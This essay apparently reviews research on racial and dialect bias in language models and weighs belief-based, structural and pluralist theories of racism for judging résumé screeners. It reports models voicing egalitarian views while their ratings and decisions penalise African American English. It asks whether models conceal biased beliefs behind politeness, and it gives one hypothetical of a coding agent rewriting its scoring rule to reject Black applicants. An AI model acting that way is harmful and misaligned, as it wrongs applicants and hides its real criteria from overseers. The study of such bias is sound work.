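In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split without using dialect. They first gave GPT-4 three standard tests of bias, and it did very well. For instance, when a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, it correctly indicated this 98% of the time.

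They then adapted the implicit association test, which times people's answers, to score word pairings instead. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each one. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The researchers scored each response by adding the share of words paired with "black" that were unpleasant to the share of words paired with "white" that were pleasant, then subtracting 1. GPT-4's response scored 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum, while a response with no pattern would score about 0.

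Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found biased associations for 19 of them, with the strongest for race. But the words "black" and "dark" produced larger effects than names of African origin, and Asian and Hispanic names produced no effect. Part of the effect may therefore come from the colour words themselves, since English speakers also use them for moods and magic, and the test did not let the model answer that neither word fitted.

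The results of a second test, in which models made decisions, are harder to explain in this way. The researchers had a model write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate as the executive. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a milder example in which the model decides which of two preschoolers in a drawing competition, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". A single answer would hardly be objectionable, but a model that nearly always gave "painful" to the Black child would have a bias.

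Models refused to answer about 20% of the decision questions but none of the word lists. Their further training seems to have taught them to avoid situations that look like discrimination, and the word lists don't look like discrimination. Biases were weaker on average in decisions than in word lists, but Bai and colleagues found that the association test still helped predict biased decisions, and did so better than older measures based on how a model represents words internally.

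### Results for newer models

Both effects have appeared in later studies. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji tested ten models that anyone could download. They measured how strongly each model linked 260 statements with adjectives that might matter to a landlord, a neighbour or a flatmate. All ten linked African American English with more negative adjectives than they did standard English.

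Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated tweets in African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when they saw a tweet in both dialects together, as they might when ranking job candidates. This increase was not consistent across the versions of Llama tested. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found more favourable associations when race was explicit. But both results could be right, because naming a dialect in a prompt is different from naming African Americans.

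The word association test still detects bias, too. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used it in medical settings and found an average score of 0.38 across all topics and 0.61 for race. Larger models tended to score higher.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models, most of them from 2025, covering fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They compared answers that a model gave immediately with answers it gave after writing out its reasoning:

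| Developer's models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Anthropic comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because Apsel and Jones used Claude Opus 4.1 both times and changed only whether its reasoning was on.

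The association test has therefore become a less reliable sign of how a model behaves in use, since many current models reason by default. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji claim in a commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), that many biases are growing with each generation of models, but that is too pessimistic as a general rule. Reasoning greatly reduced bias in two of the four model families that Apsel and Jones tested, and recent résumé tests found little or no bias against Black names. The evidence on dialect is more worrying, but Kondapally and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

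### What the split could mean

Suppose a model generates the statement that African Americans are as intelligent as anyone else, but rates the writer of a tweet in African American English as less intelligent than the writer of its translation. The model may believe neither the statement nor what the rating implies. Training may have rewarded the statement, and the rating may depend on how the prompt was worded. The contradiction alone doesn't show that the model lacks these beliefs, since people contradict themselves too. Hofmann and colleagues also found that the dialect led to worse ratings, job prospects and verdicts, which would be surprising if the answers were arbitrary. But averages over thousands of tweets can lean in one direction even if a model's answers about any one person are inconsistent.

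Alternatively, the model might have two conflicting beliefs. A woman may admire a newspaper columnist and despise the man who practises the trumpet upstairs without realising that they are the same person. Similarly, a model might think well of African Americans and badly of people who write in a certain way, without connecting the two. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. Sun and colleagues found that models with further training tended not to represent race in their early internal processing when the context was ambiguous, for instance when "black" could be just a colour. They suggest that the models' safeguards therefore failed to activate, and found that the further training had increased bias on word association tests.

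Another possibility is that the rating expresses what the model believes, and the egalitarian statement is only politeness. Marin-Llobet and colleagues come close to this view, writing that training teaches a model "to state the unbiased answer" while a biased association continues to drive its decisions. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2026 study of ten models that found biased preferences in the models' internal activity before they produced any output, and concluded that further training suppresses such preferences without removing them. Politeness can also change the tone of a stereotype without changing its content. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models, when asked to write in African American English, produced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in extremely positive language.

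Politeness can explain why a model might hide something, but what it hides need not be a belief. Someone who hears "salt" and thinks of "pepper" has made an association but hasn't formed an opinion. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, a 2022 psychology paper, reviews evidence that African American names appear near negative words more often than European American names do. A model trained on such text could learn the pattern without having any view on whether it is fair or true.

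Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral although it often appears near words like "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, although it had sharply reduced the social ones in some models. The reduction must therefore depend on something specific to social stereotypes, perhaps a learned rule against expressing them or a belief in equality that affects the answer only when the model reasons first.

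For the older models, the best explanation is probably an association combined with trained politeness. It explains why they respond with praise when a prompt mentions race but with hostility when it contains only dialect, and why human ratings didn't change the hostility. It also fits the finding that naming the dialect made matters worse, if developers had trained the models to be careful about races but not about dialects. Association is also the simpler explanation for these models, since Smolin and Wilder found less sign of stable beliefs in weaker models. Highly capable models, however, seem to have fairly stable beliefs about other subjects, so we can't rule out racial beliefs by arguing that these models have no beliefs at all.

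### Race, prestige and intention

A low opinion of people who use a dialect may not be about their race. African American English differs from standard English in prestige as well as in who speaks it, and a model might respond to either. Abdullah and Orji tried to separate prestige from race by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of formal education, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". Speakers of both share a nationality, and an American landlord would see them as the same race.

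The models penalised Pidgin most heavily. They preferred Nigerian Standard English to standard American English when assessing tenants, but penalised it for closer relationships, such as with a flatmate. Prestige seems to explain the preference, while something closer to ethnic prejudice seems to explain the penalty. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and only two native speakers checked them, so the comparison partly reflects how that model imitates Nigerian writing.

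If prestige explains most of a model's bias, the case that the model has a racial attitude is weaker, but its outputs can still be discriminatory because dialect acts as a proxy for race. Sun and colleagues' explanation of why the bias escapes the safeguards also gives reason to doubt that the bias is a racial belief, since a model that isn't representing race at a given moment can hardly be applying a belief about it. Even so, Scott's account leaves open whether a bias that doesn't represent race can make someone racist.

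The evidence for racist intentions is weaker still. In the dialect and association tests, models gave one-word answers or ratings, which give little opportunity for planning. To intend to discriminate, a model would have to adopt the goal of treating one race worse, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and keep adjusting its behaviour to achieve it. A coding agent that rewrote its own scoring rule whenever too many Black applicants passed would be a plausible example. If a model's written reasoning showed no such plan, that would not prove it had none, because Karvonen and Marks found racial differences in hiring decisions whose written justifications contained no hint of race.

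### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Smolin and Wilder's method could help decide between these explanations. Suppose researchers collected short statements from 500 students who later took the same exam, and prepared each statement in both dialects. They could then ask a model many different questions about whether each student would pass. If the model has no beliefs about the students, its answers to some questions will be of little use in predicting its answers to others.

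If a language model has beliefs, its bets should match its estimates. Suppose the model gives a student a 70% chance of passing based on the standard English version and 55% based on the other. A bet that wins two points if the student passes and loses three if not is worth taking only when the chance of passing is above 60%, so the model should accept it in the first case and decline it in the second. If the gap appeared in the model's choice of adjectives but not in its estimates or bets, that would suggest an association rather than a belief.

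The researchers could test whether an egalitarian statement is only politeness by asking the model whether students who use the dialect are less likely to pass, and also offering it bets on the answer. A model that denies any difference but regularly bets on one is probably being polite. If it also bets as though there were no difference, its statement is guiding some of its choices, which would suggest that it has two beliefs it hasn't connected. Two numbers should then predict its answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder found that two numbers did no better than one on their own problems, but none of those problems involved a conflict between what a model says and how it treats people.

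Researchers could also test whether the model has a belief or only an association by giving it more information about a student. If it has a belief about whether the student will pass, the dialect should influence its estimate much less once it is given the student's marks in several practice exams. If it has only an association, the dialect might lower the estimate just as much as before. But a prejudiced person may also discount good marks, so the researchers should check whether the model gives the same marks less weight when a student uses the dialect.

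Finally, researchers can alter a model's internal states, which psychologists can rarely do so precisely with people. They might find a pattern of activity that tracks the model's assessment of a student's ability, and then strengthen or weaken it. If this changed the model's estimates, bets and explanations together, a representationalist would have good evidence of a belief. If the same pattern appeared when a prompt named African Americans, but later processing kept it from affecting the answer, that would be the best evidence so far that a model was concealing a racial belief.

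## Racism as a feature of social structures

If researchers ran all of these tests and found no racial beliefs in a language model, the model would not be racist on a doxastic account. It could still be racist on a structural account, because a program without beliefs can help keep racial groups unequal, just as a zoning law can.

### From racist acts to racial systems

The term "institutional racism" comes from *Black Power* (1967), by the activist Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton. Their example of individual racism is a church bombing in Birmingham, Alabama, in which white terrorists killed several Black children. Most people deplored the bombing. They contrast it with the deaths of five hundred Black babies in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care, which they call institutional racism. Institutional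 racism draws less condemnation because it comes from respected institutions doing their ordinary work, and it is hard to trace to particular people.

Their account is only partly structural, however. They define racism as basing decisions on race for the purpose of subordinating a racial group, and they hold that institutional racism relies on widespread anti-Black attitudes. On that view, one might expect institutional racism to fade as attitudes improve.

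Bonilla-Silva (1997), in *Rethinking Racism*, gives a reason to think racism might not depend on individual beliefs or intentions. He describes "racialised social systems", societies that sort people into races and distribute pay, political power and esteem partly on that basis. The wider the gap between the races' life chances, the more racialised the society. The methods can change while the gap remains, as when subtler practices replaced legal segregation in the United States. Researchers who ask white Americans whether they would object to a Black friend coming to dinner will therefore conclude that racism is declining, and miss much of what keeps Black people worse off. Bonilla-Silva reserves the word "racism" for the ideology that justifies such a system, though many who build on his theory apply it to the system itself. In *What Makes Systemic Racism Systemic?*, Bonilla-Silva (2021)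 adds that everyone takes part in reproducing the racial order, so looking for "the racist" is of limited use.

### Why shared false beliefs are not enough

Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, asks what best explains why racial inequality persists. Shelby attributes it to ideology, meaning widely held beliefs that misrepresent society and so sustain injustice. Haslanger agrees that ideology is involved but doubts that shared beliefs can explain why the inequality persists.

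Explaining racism by people's beliefs leaves the beliefs themselves unexplained. If employers turn Black applicants away because they think Black people are lazy, we still need to know why so many employers think so. The belief is false, so its truth can't be the reason. Haslanger argues that people learn what each race supposedly deserves from what they see around them, such as good schools in white suburbs and toxic waste in poor Black neighbourhoods. On this account, inequality produces the beliefs at least as much as it results from them.

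People can also sustain the same practice for different reasons. An estate agent thinking about property prices, a lender following office routine and a buyer who wants a short drive to work may together keep a neighbourhood white. The reasons people give can change over the decades while what they do stays much the same.

People who disagree may still share a harmful concept. Two teachers arguing about whether a pupil's behaviour is "ghetto" hold opposite beliefs, but both use a concept that ties bad behaviour to poor Black neighbourhoods. Haslanger thinks ideology consists largely of such concepts, along with the stereotypes, scripts and habits of attention that people pick up as they learn to get along with others. Correcting someone's false belief may leave all of these in place.

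Haslanger therefore identifies racism with a web of unjust practices, such as residential segregation, biased hiring and police brutality. Social meanings guide these practices, the practices distribute money, schooling and safety, and the resulting distribution makes the meanings seem accurate. When one part changes, others may adjust so that the racial hierarchy survives in a new form. Explaining its survival by ideology alone would be like explaining a room's steady temperature by the thermostat setting without mentioning the heating.

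This is a good argument against treating beliefs as the whole explanation, but the thermostat setting still matters, and changing widespread beliefs might weaken the system. Haslanger also allows that Shelby's view may be subtler than the one she criticizes, and that she and Shelby may be answering different questions.

### Racist institutions without racist members

In *What Does It Mean to Say "The Criminal Justice System Is Racist"?* (2023), Wirts says that many police officers, prosecutors and judges are probably racists, but thinks this doesn't explain why so many share the same ill will, or how decisions in different offices combine. One study of Miami and Philadelphia found that judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to require money bail from Black defendants than from white ones, and set it $9,923 higher. Defendants who can't pay wait in jail. Another study found that such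 detention in Philadelphia raised the likelihood of conviction by 13% and the length of the sentence by 42%. The typical white family has eight times the wealth of the typical Black family, so even a judge who set the same bail for everyone would jail more Black defendants.

Wirts concludes that an institution is racist if its policies, together with those of other institutions, work as if someone had designed them to keep a racial group down, even if nobody did. In the criminal justice system, when police stop and jail Black people more often, more people also come to associate Black people with crime, and that stereotype leads to further stops.

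Unlike Garcia's account, this one makes harm necessary for racism. Wirts adapts a real court case from St Louis County, where a prosecutor's office removed postal workers from juries. In Wirts's version, half the postal workers are Black, compared with 18% of residents, and the prosecutor secretly wants fewer Black jurors. Decades later, the policy is still in force, but the prosecutor is dead, nobody knows his motive, and only 10% of postal workers are Black. The policy may still be racist on the infection model, but Wirts thinks it is now merely silly.

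Harm is not enough, though. Garcia imagines extraterrestrials who know nothing about race and fire a weapon that happens to hit Africa. Wirts agrees that they aren't racist, and so requires a non-accidental connection between the harm and the group's race. The fare rise that Lawrence asked about can meet this condition. If Black residents are poorer and live where they need buses because of earlier discrimination, it is no accident that the rise hurts them most.

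Cabezas's *Is Affirmative Action Racist?* gives an example closer to the résumé case. Many firms fill jobs by asking employees to recommend people, which is cheap and often produces good candidates. Employees can recommend friends without thinking about race. But segregation has kept Black people out of many white social networks, so they hear about fewer jobs. Shelby would call such a firm "extrinsically" racist, meaning that the racism lies in its effects and not in its goals, its rules or the way its staff apply them.

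Shelby also requires that the effects encourage racist attitudes, as high Black unemployment encourages the stereotype that Black people don't want to work. Cabezas objects that affirmative action would then be racist, since studies suggest that many white people react to it by resenting Black people and adopting stereotypes about them. Cabezas reverses the condition, so that an institution that perpetuates racial disadvantage is extrinsically racist if a racist ideology makes its impact look legitimate. Today this is often "colourblind" ideology, according to which discrimination is a thing of the past and remaining inequalities result from individual choices. An employer who defended a résumé screener by pointing out that software can't see skin colour would be drawing on the same ideology.

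### From society to model and back

Segregation in a city might keep most Black residents out of the networks through which people become managers. News reports, company websites and biographies from that city would then mention more white managers than Black ones. Some of the writers might be prejudiced, but the pattern would appear even if every sentence they wrote were true.

A language model trained on this text learns the pattern, including connections that no single document contains. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) illustrates this with *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae. Writers rarely mention them together, but "outnumbered" often appears near each, which is enough for a model to relate them. In the same way, a model might connect a name with a district, the district with a school, and the school with low-paid work,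 which is one source of the proxy problem.

In a hypothetical example, managers at five firms each unfairly reject 30% of qualified Black applicants, independently of one another. The chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the firms instead use one model that unfairly rejects 30% of these applicants and always makes the same decision about the same person, 30% lose all five jobs. Real deployments would be less uniform, because employers write different instructions, and Karvonen and Marks found that instructions can change the size of a racial gap.

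The people the model rejects don't become managers, so they can't recommend friends, and later news reports and biographies will again mention few Black managers. Developers may train the next model on that text. Haslanger's theory would lead us to expect this kind of loop, which works without the model having any beliefs or intentions.

The evidence for the early steps is stronger than for the later ones. Many experiments show that models learn racial patterns from text, but Resnik searched the literature, asked experts, and still found systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory surprisingly hard to find. The loop also does not necessarily disadvantage Black applicants. A model that penalises African American English would reinforce the existing inequality, but where a current model slightly favours Black names, its decisions would work against that inequality.

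On a structural account, whether a screener contributes to racism depends on the society around it as well as on the model. Haslanger gives the example of a city that spaces six public swimming pools evenly across its map, which seems fair only if one ignores that poor residents live crowded together in the southeast, while many households in the north have their own pools. Similarly, a screener might favour applicants whom a current employee has recommended. If it made the same decision on identical résumés whatever the name, it would pass a test that changes only the names, but it would still shut out people whom segregation has kept out of current employees' networks. Bonilla-Silva makes the same criticism of studies that compare Black and white people of the same class, because they leave out how race affected which class people ended up in.

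### Does the design make bias inevitable?

Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from what a language model is. In the first stage of training, a developer adjusts the model to minimise its cross-entropy,

H = −Σ P(w) log Q(w),

where P(w) is the probability that people write a sequence of words w, and Q(w) is the probability that the model gives it. The sum covers all possible sequences, and H is lowest when Q equals P. The best possible score therefore goes to a model that reproduces human writing exactly, stereotypes included. Suppose that people continue a certain sentence about a nurse with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that gives these same probabilities scores about 0.33 on this choice, while one that gives each pronoun 50% scores a worse 0.69.

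Only some of these patterns are objectionable. Resnik compares three statements about nurses in the United States, that they work in healthcare, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true and is harmless to rely on. The third is also statistically true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three appear in training as facts about which words occur together, and Resnik argues that a model has no basis for telling them apart.

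Resnik thinks training on human ratings can't fully solve this. It replaces the biases of the many people who wrote the text with those of a small group of raters and developers, and standards of offence keep changing. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original state, because otherwise it may produce gibberish that happens to earn high ratings. So they must balance removing harmful patterns against keeping useful ones, though they can't clearly tell the two apart. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pressing on one part makes another bulge.

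The conclusion is too strong. Resnik concedes that the article does not prove that models fail to learn the relevant distinctions, and ordinary text gives them some evidence of these distinctions. People write about male nurses without any sense of contradiction, but not about nurses who have never had anything to do with healthcare. They also write complaints about being mistaken for a nurse, and to predict those complaints a model has to learn something about which assumptions people resent. Resnik accepts that a model can describe such distinctions, but doubts that they govern its underlying associations.

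Even if the associations always remain, they need not affect every decision. Resnik suggests treating harmful bias as the degree to which a system's outputs depend on information it should not use. By that standard, a model that associates nurses with women but ignores gender when it ranks applicants is not harmfully biased in its rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran's tests suggest that current models can meet this standard, so harmful bias in a given task is avoidable. The balloon comparison still fits some results well, especially Törnberg's contrast between names and dialect. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a developer who has removed the biases people test for should expect to find others.

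Resnik's account of the cause is also too narrow. If the same training procedure used text from a society without racial inequality, the model would have far fewer racial patterns to learn. Resnik's argument assumes that models are trained on a huge, largely unselected sample of human writing, and Resnik accepts that the conclusion could change if developers chose the text more carefully or gave models evidence other than text.

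As a remedy, Resnik tentatively suggests building systems that separate a word's stable meaning from what people happen to associate with it. This would work well for "nurse", whose meaning includes nothing about gender, but less well for the concepts that worry Haslanger. When "ghetto" is used as an insult, the stereotype is part of its meaning, so a system that preserved the meaning would preserve the stereotype too.

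### Does the account count too much as racist?

Nearly every institution in an unequal society affects racial groups differently, so critics worry that structural accounts imply that almost everything is racist. Garcia argues that these accounts confuse racism with its effects, which are as distinct from it as a war's aftermath is from the war. *Advancing the Scientific Study of Structural Racism* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares racism with Freudian psychiatry, Marxism and neoclassical economics, as a way of looking at the world that can explain anything. The blogger doesn't dismiss such approaches, but regards them as frameworks for research rather than theories that evidence could refute.

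This worry is serious for language models. Every general-purpose model learns from the writing of unequal societies, and people use it in those societies. If that were enough to make a model racist, the word would apply to all of them and would not help an employer choose between two.

Wirts's requirement of a non-accidental connection rules out the extraterrestrial example but few other cases. In the United States, almost anything that costs poor people money will hurt Black people more, for reasons that go back to slavery and segregation. Wirts makes this point about fare rises in nearly all American cities. Wirts could reply that a policy must also work together with others to keep Black people disadvantaged, and that some price rises do little to contribute to this.

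Cabezas's condition is narrower because it requires both a harmful impact and an ideology that makes the impact look acceptable. A screener that left Black applicants no worse off would not qualify, whatever text its developer used. Awkwardly, word-of-mouth hiring would also no longer count as racist if the public stopped making excuses for it and admitted it was unjust, even if firms kept it because it was cheap. It seems more natural to treat the excuses as part of why a racist practice survives than as part of what makes it racist.

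The charge that structural racism can explain anything is easier to answer if researchers name a mechanism. If firms stopped hiring by word of mouth and still hired no more Black applicants than before, that would be evidence against Cabezas's explanation of their hiring.

### Lone racists and dominant groups

Garcia's bigot is too isolated to hurt anyone, so he contributes nothing to racial inequality, yet Wirts agrees that almost everyone would call him a racist. The eccentric who swaps the usual stereotypes about Indians and Jews raises the same difficulty. So would a hobbyist who trained a model to insult a group that no society oppresses and never let anyone else use it. Wirts replies that institutions aren't people, and that an account of one need not cover the other. This is reasonable, but it means that a structural account of institutions doesn't explain what makes a person a racist.

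Some readers will also suspect that structural accounts excuse bias against a dominant group. Ture and Hamilton denied that Black Power was "racism in reverse", arguing that racism means excluding people to subjugate them, while their movement sought a share of power. Cabezas similarly argues that affirmative action treats people differently by race, but it doesn't presume that anyone has a lower moral status, and it serves legitimate ends such as correcting past injustice.

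That defence does not automatically cover a language model. In some of Karvonen and Marks's tests, models favoured Black candidates. On most structural accounts this is not racism against white applicants, since it doesn't help to keep them at the bottom of a racial hierarchy. But no one chose the preference to correct an injustice, and no one set its size or decided when it should end. A white applicant who lost an interview because of it could fairly call the decision discriminatory. Defenders of structural accounts should say plainly that a preference can be unacceptable even if it is not racist.

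### What to repair

If racism is a whole web of practices, it can be hard to know where to start. Bonilla-Silva and Lewis (2026), who are structural theorists themselves, acknowledge this problem in *Mechanisms and mechanics of racial hierarchy*. They warn that without more attention to how racial hierarchies work, structural theories have "a tinge of functionalism and mystery". In *Rethinking racism again*, Bonilla-Silva (2026) tries to partly solve the problem. He argues that racial structures depend mainly on habits that pass for normal conduct, and much less on highly racist people.

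Mitchell-Yellin objects that reform also depends on individuals. A racist institution may keep running whatever its staff think, but it is unlikely to change unless someone in charge notices the problem and wants to solve it. A defender of the structural view can accept this, because what sustains an injustice may differ from what is needed to end it. Even an employer who wants to repair a screener has to know what is wrong with it.

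The best reply is to trace particular mechanisms, as Wirts does with bail. Suppose an employer finds that its screener advances fewer Black applicants because it rewards recommendations from current staff, most of whom are white. Deleting names won't help. The employer could tell the model to ignore recommendations, which would be quick, or advertise every job openly, which would also reach people who never hear about openings now. If Haslanger is right that other parts of a system tend to adjust, the employer should then check who gets hired as well as who gets an interview, in case managers start asking for recommendations at the next stage.

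## Whether one definition must cover people, institutions and software

A structural account can explain why word-of-mouth hiring is racist, but it does little to explain why a bigot too isolated to harm anyone is racist. A doxastic (belief-based) account easily explains the bigot's racism but not that of the hiring practice, which a firm may keep up although nobody there has a view about race. Monists hold that one kind of thing, such as a person or a social structure, is racist in the primary sense, and that anything else is racist only through its connection to that kind, if at all. Pluralists hold that people, institutions and artefacts can each be racist under their own conditions. A monist who starts from people will ask whose attitudes shaped a résumé screener, while a pluralist can ask what would make the screener racist in its own right.

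### The case for pluralism

*That's (Also) Racist!*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, argues that individualists and structuralists both wrongly assume that only certain kinds of entity can be racist. It defends "entity type pluralism" instead. The criticism doesn't fully apply to Garcia, who allows that laws and institutions can be racist, though only because people's attitudes have infected them, or to Wirts, who offers an account of institutions without claiming that it covers people. But it does apply to anyone who infers from a good theory of institutions that a powerless bigot isn't racist.

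Blum gives examples that support pluralism. The statement that Black people are subhuman is repulsive whatever leads someone to believe it. A swastika is a racist symbol even if the person displaying it just thinks it looks cool. Schools that sort children into classes by measured ability may deprive Black and Latino children of equal opportunities, even if the teachers assume nothing about those children's talents. The statement is objectionable because of its content, the symbol because of its history, and the sorting because of its effect on children's education.

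A monist might try to explain individual racism in terms of structures by saying that people are racist to the extent that their actions sustain racial inequality. Blum tests this idea on two white homeowners. One dislikes Black people and falsely tells a Black buyer that her house has already been sold. The other doesn't dislike Black people, but she expects prices to fall if the neighbourhood becomes mostly Black, so she sells early, to a Black buyer, and may encourage other white owners to leave. The second owner may do more to segregate the neighbourhood, while the first owner's refusal might even help to keep it mixed. Yet the first owner behaves worse, and most people would call her, rather than the second owner, a racist.

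In *Oppressive Things*, Liao and Huebner argue that racism has physical components, such as artefacts and built spaces, as well as psychological and social ones, and that each kind shapes the others. If so, a program could be part of racism even if its racism didn't come from anyone's mind.

Pluralists have to explain why such different things deserve the same word. Scott, discussing what makes a person racist, warns that adding conditions from several theories to deal with counterexamples is ad hoc and may count too much as racist. Pluralists can answer that they apply each condition to a different kind of thing, so a harmful effect that makes a school practice racist need not make a teacher racist. This reduces the risk of counting too much as racist, but it doesn't explain what racist statements, practices and teachers have in common.

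### Has the word been stretched too far?

Blum doubts that a single definition of racism is worth looking for, and he worries about using the word too widely. Americans rarely used "racism" before the 1960s, yet in 1830 the Black abolitionist David Walker condemned slaveholders as "cruel, avaricious, and unmerciful" without using it. Blum thinks the newer word obscures differences that older moral language made clear.

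Blum imagines Jane, who uses "racism" for anything that goes wrong involving race, and Lourdes, who uses it only for grave wrongs. Suppose a teacher turns to the only Black student whenever the class discusses race. If Jane calls this racist, Lourdes will think she is accusing the teacher of something terrible, and if Lourdes says it isn't racist, Jane will think she is excusing it. Blum would have both of them first try another description, such as "insensitive" or "unjust".

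Critics call this stretching "conceptual inflation". In *Conceptual Inflation*, Liao and Hansen (2026) separate two complaints that often go together: that people apply "racist" to more things than before, and that the word condemns less strongly than it did. They also distinguish applying the word to milder cases of the same kind from applying it to new kinds of thing. Pluralism encourages the second. The sociologist Robert Miles complained in 1989 that writers in the 1960s had extended the concept of racism to institutions, when it had once covered only individuals and beliefs.

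To test that history, Liao and Hansen classified the uses of "racist" as an adjective before 1967 in a large collection of American texts. They found 21 clear cases about individuals or their attitudes and 20 about institutions or policies. The earliest clear institutional case, from 1942, concerned courts that tried Black men for allegedly raping white women. The earliest clear individual case came six years later. Liao and Hansen don't consider this conclusive, since the collection contains transcription errors and many uses were hard to classify. A "racist court" might also mean a court full of racist judges. The count is good evidence that people called institutions racist before 1967, but it doesn't show what they thought made an institution racist.

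*Measuring conceptual inflation* (Hansen and Liao, 2024) compares how people of different ages use the word "racist". Its three studies found equivocal evidence that the word now covers slightly more things and no evidence that it has lost moral force. Linguists who use this method treat older people's usage as a record of the past, so the method could miss a change that every generation adopted together. Still, critics who say the word has lost its moral force now need evidence of their own.

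Ordinary English can also mark how serious a case is. In earlier work, Liao and Hansen found that people write "slightly racist" far more often than "almost racist". Words that go naturally with "slightly", such as "dirty", apply to anything with even a little of the relevant quality, whereas "clean" goes more naturally with "almost". Liao and Hansen conclude that "racist" already covers mild cases, so the critics are the ones who want to change its meaning.

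This research is a better answer to the worry about moral force than to Blum's worry about hiding differences. An employer who learns only that its screener is "racist" doesn't know whether an engineer wrote in a preference, the model penalises a dialect, or it rewards recommendations from a mostly white staff, and each problem needs a different fix. But avoiding the word also has drawbacks. According to Liao and Hansen, the philosopher Michael Hardimon objects that a narrow definition gives white people's sensitivities too much weight and wrongly leaves out racial indifference. Speakers can avoid much of the confusion by adding a few words, as in "racist in effect but not in intent". Pluralists especially have reason to do this, because on their view "racist" alone doesn't specify which condition something meets.

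### Scott's argument from bias

Scott, who explains personal racism by biasing attitudes, suggests that bias is what racist people, institutions and algorithms share. The argument comes in the closing remarks of the 2025 article, as a further advantage of the account, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People, institutions and algorithms can all be racially biased.
2. Whether something is biased depends on the norms that apply to it.
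3. People are first of all thinking and feeling beings, so the norms that matter for personal racism are norms of thought and feeling.
4. We care about algorithms, institutions and other things with a function because of what they bring about, so the norms that matter for them concern outcomes.
5. Racism can therefore be racial bias in every case, even though we look for it in a person's attitudes and in an algorithm's results.

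Kelly's account of bias as departure from a norm supports the first two premises. It also covers very different kinds of things. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists dice, laws, descriptions, grandparents and methods of predicting the weather among the things that can be biased.

Scott compares two football referees to show that norms of thought differ from norms of conduct. One knowingly ignores a team's fouls because someone is blackmailing him. The other is so patriotic that he can't believe his country's team is committing fouls. Both favour a team, but only the patriot's thinking is biased. Scott holds that personal racism requires the patriot's kind of bias, and that judging people as we judge tools would come uncomfortably close to treating them as mere means to ends.

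This is a compromise between monism and pluralism, because it treats bias as one property but uses different tests for it. Blum could reply that the shared property unites the cases only weakly. A man who thinks Black people are violent has a false picture of them, while a screener that turns away qualified Black applicants causes an unfair loss. Both can be called bias and still be different wrongs, just as a clock and a witness can both be unreliable in different ways.

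The step from "racially biased" to "racist" also needs more support. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tends to read too high for people with dark skin. Liao and Carbonell (2023), in *Materialized Oppression in Medical Tools and Technologies*, use this example to distinguish biased devices from oppressive ones, which have a harmful bias that reflects and perpetuates unjust power relations. Scott asks only whether an algorithm's effects are racially biased, and rejects the idea that racism can run in only one direction. So a screener that favoured Black applicants would seem to be as racist as one that favoured white applicants by the same amount. Scott could soften this result, since harm to an already disadvantaged group may make a bias more serious, but the screener that favoured Black applicants would still count as somewhat racist.

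### Whether only outcomes matter for software

Language models challenge Premise 4 more than the other premises. Suppose two screeners each consider 100 white and 100 Black applicants of equal ability, and each advances 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones. The first screener responds to names. The second responds only to addresses, advancing 60% of applicants from the west of the city and 40% of those from the east. All the white applicants live in the west and all the Black applicants live in the east, so the two screeners can make exactly the same decisions.

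The employer then opens an office in another city, where half of each group lives on each side. The first screener still advances 60 white and 40 Black applicants. The second now advances 50 from each group: 60% of the 50 on one side, which is 30, and 40% of the 50 on the other, which is 20. Someone who had seen only the decisions in the first city would have had no reason to expect this, and would not have known that hiding the names would fix the first screener but have no effect on the second.

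Real models also behave differently in new settings, so one set of outcomes can be a poor guide to another. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, adding realistic details to the instructions was enough to produce racial gaps. Törnberg's results for names did not predict the results for dialect.

Scott could accept all this by reading "outcomes" to include what a program would do in other places where people are likely to use it. An aircraft inspector looks for cracks in a wing that has never failed, but only because a crack might make it fail later. In the same way, a screener's internal workings can be evidence of what it will do next, without mattering for their own sake. On this reading, the first screener has the worse bias because it will discriminate by race almost anywhere, while the second will do so only where race and address are correlated.

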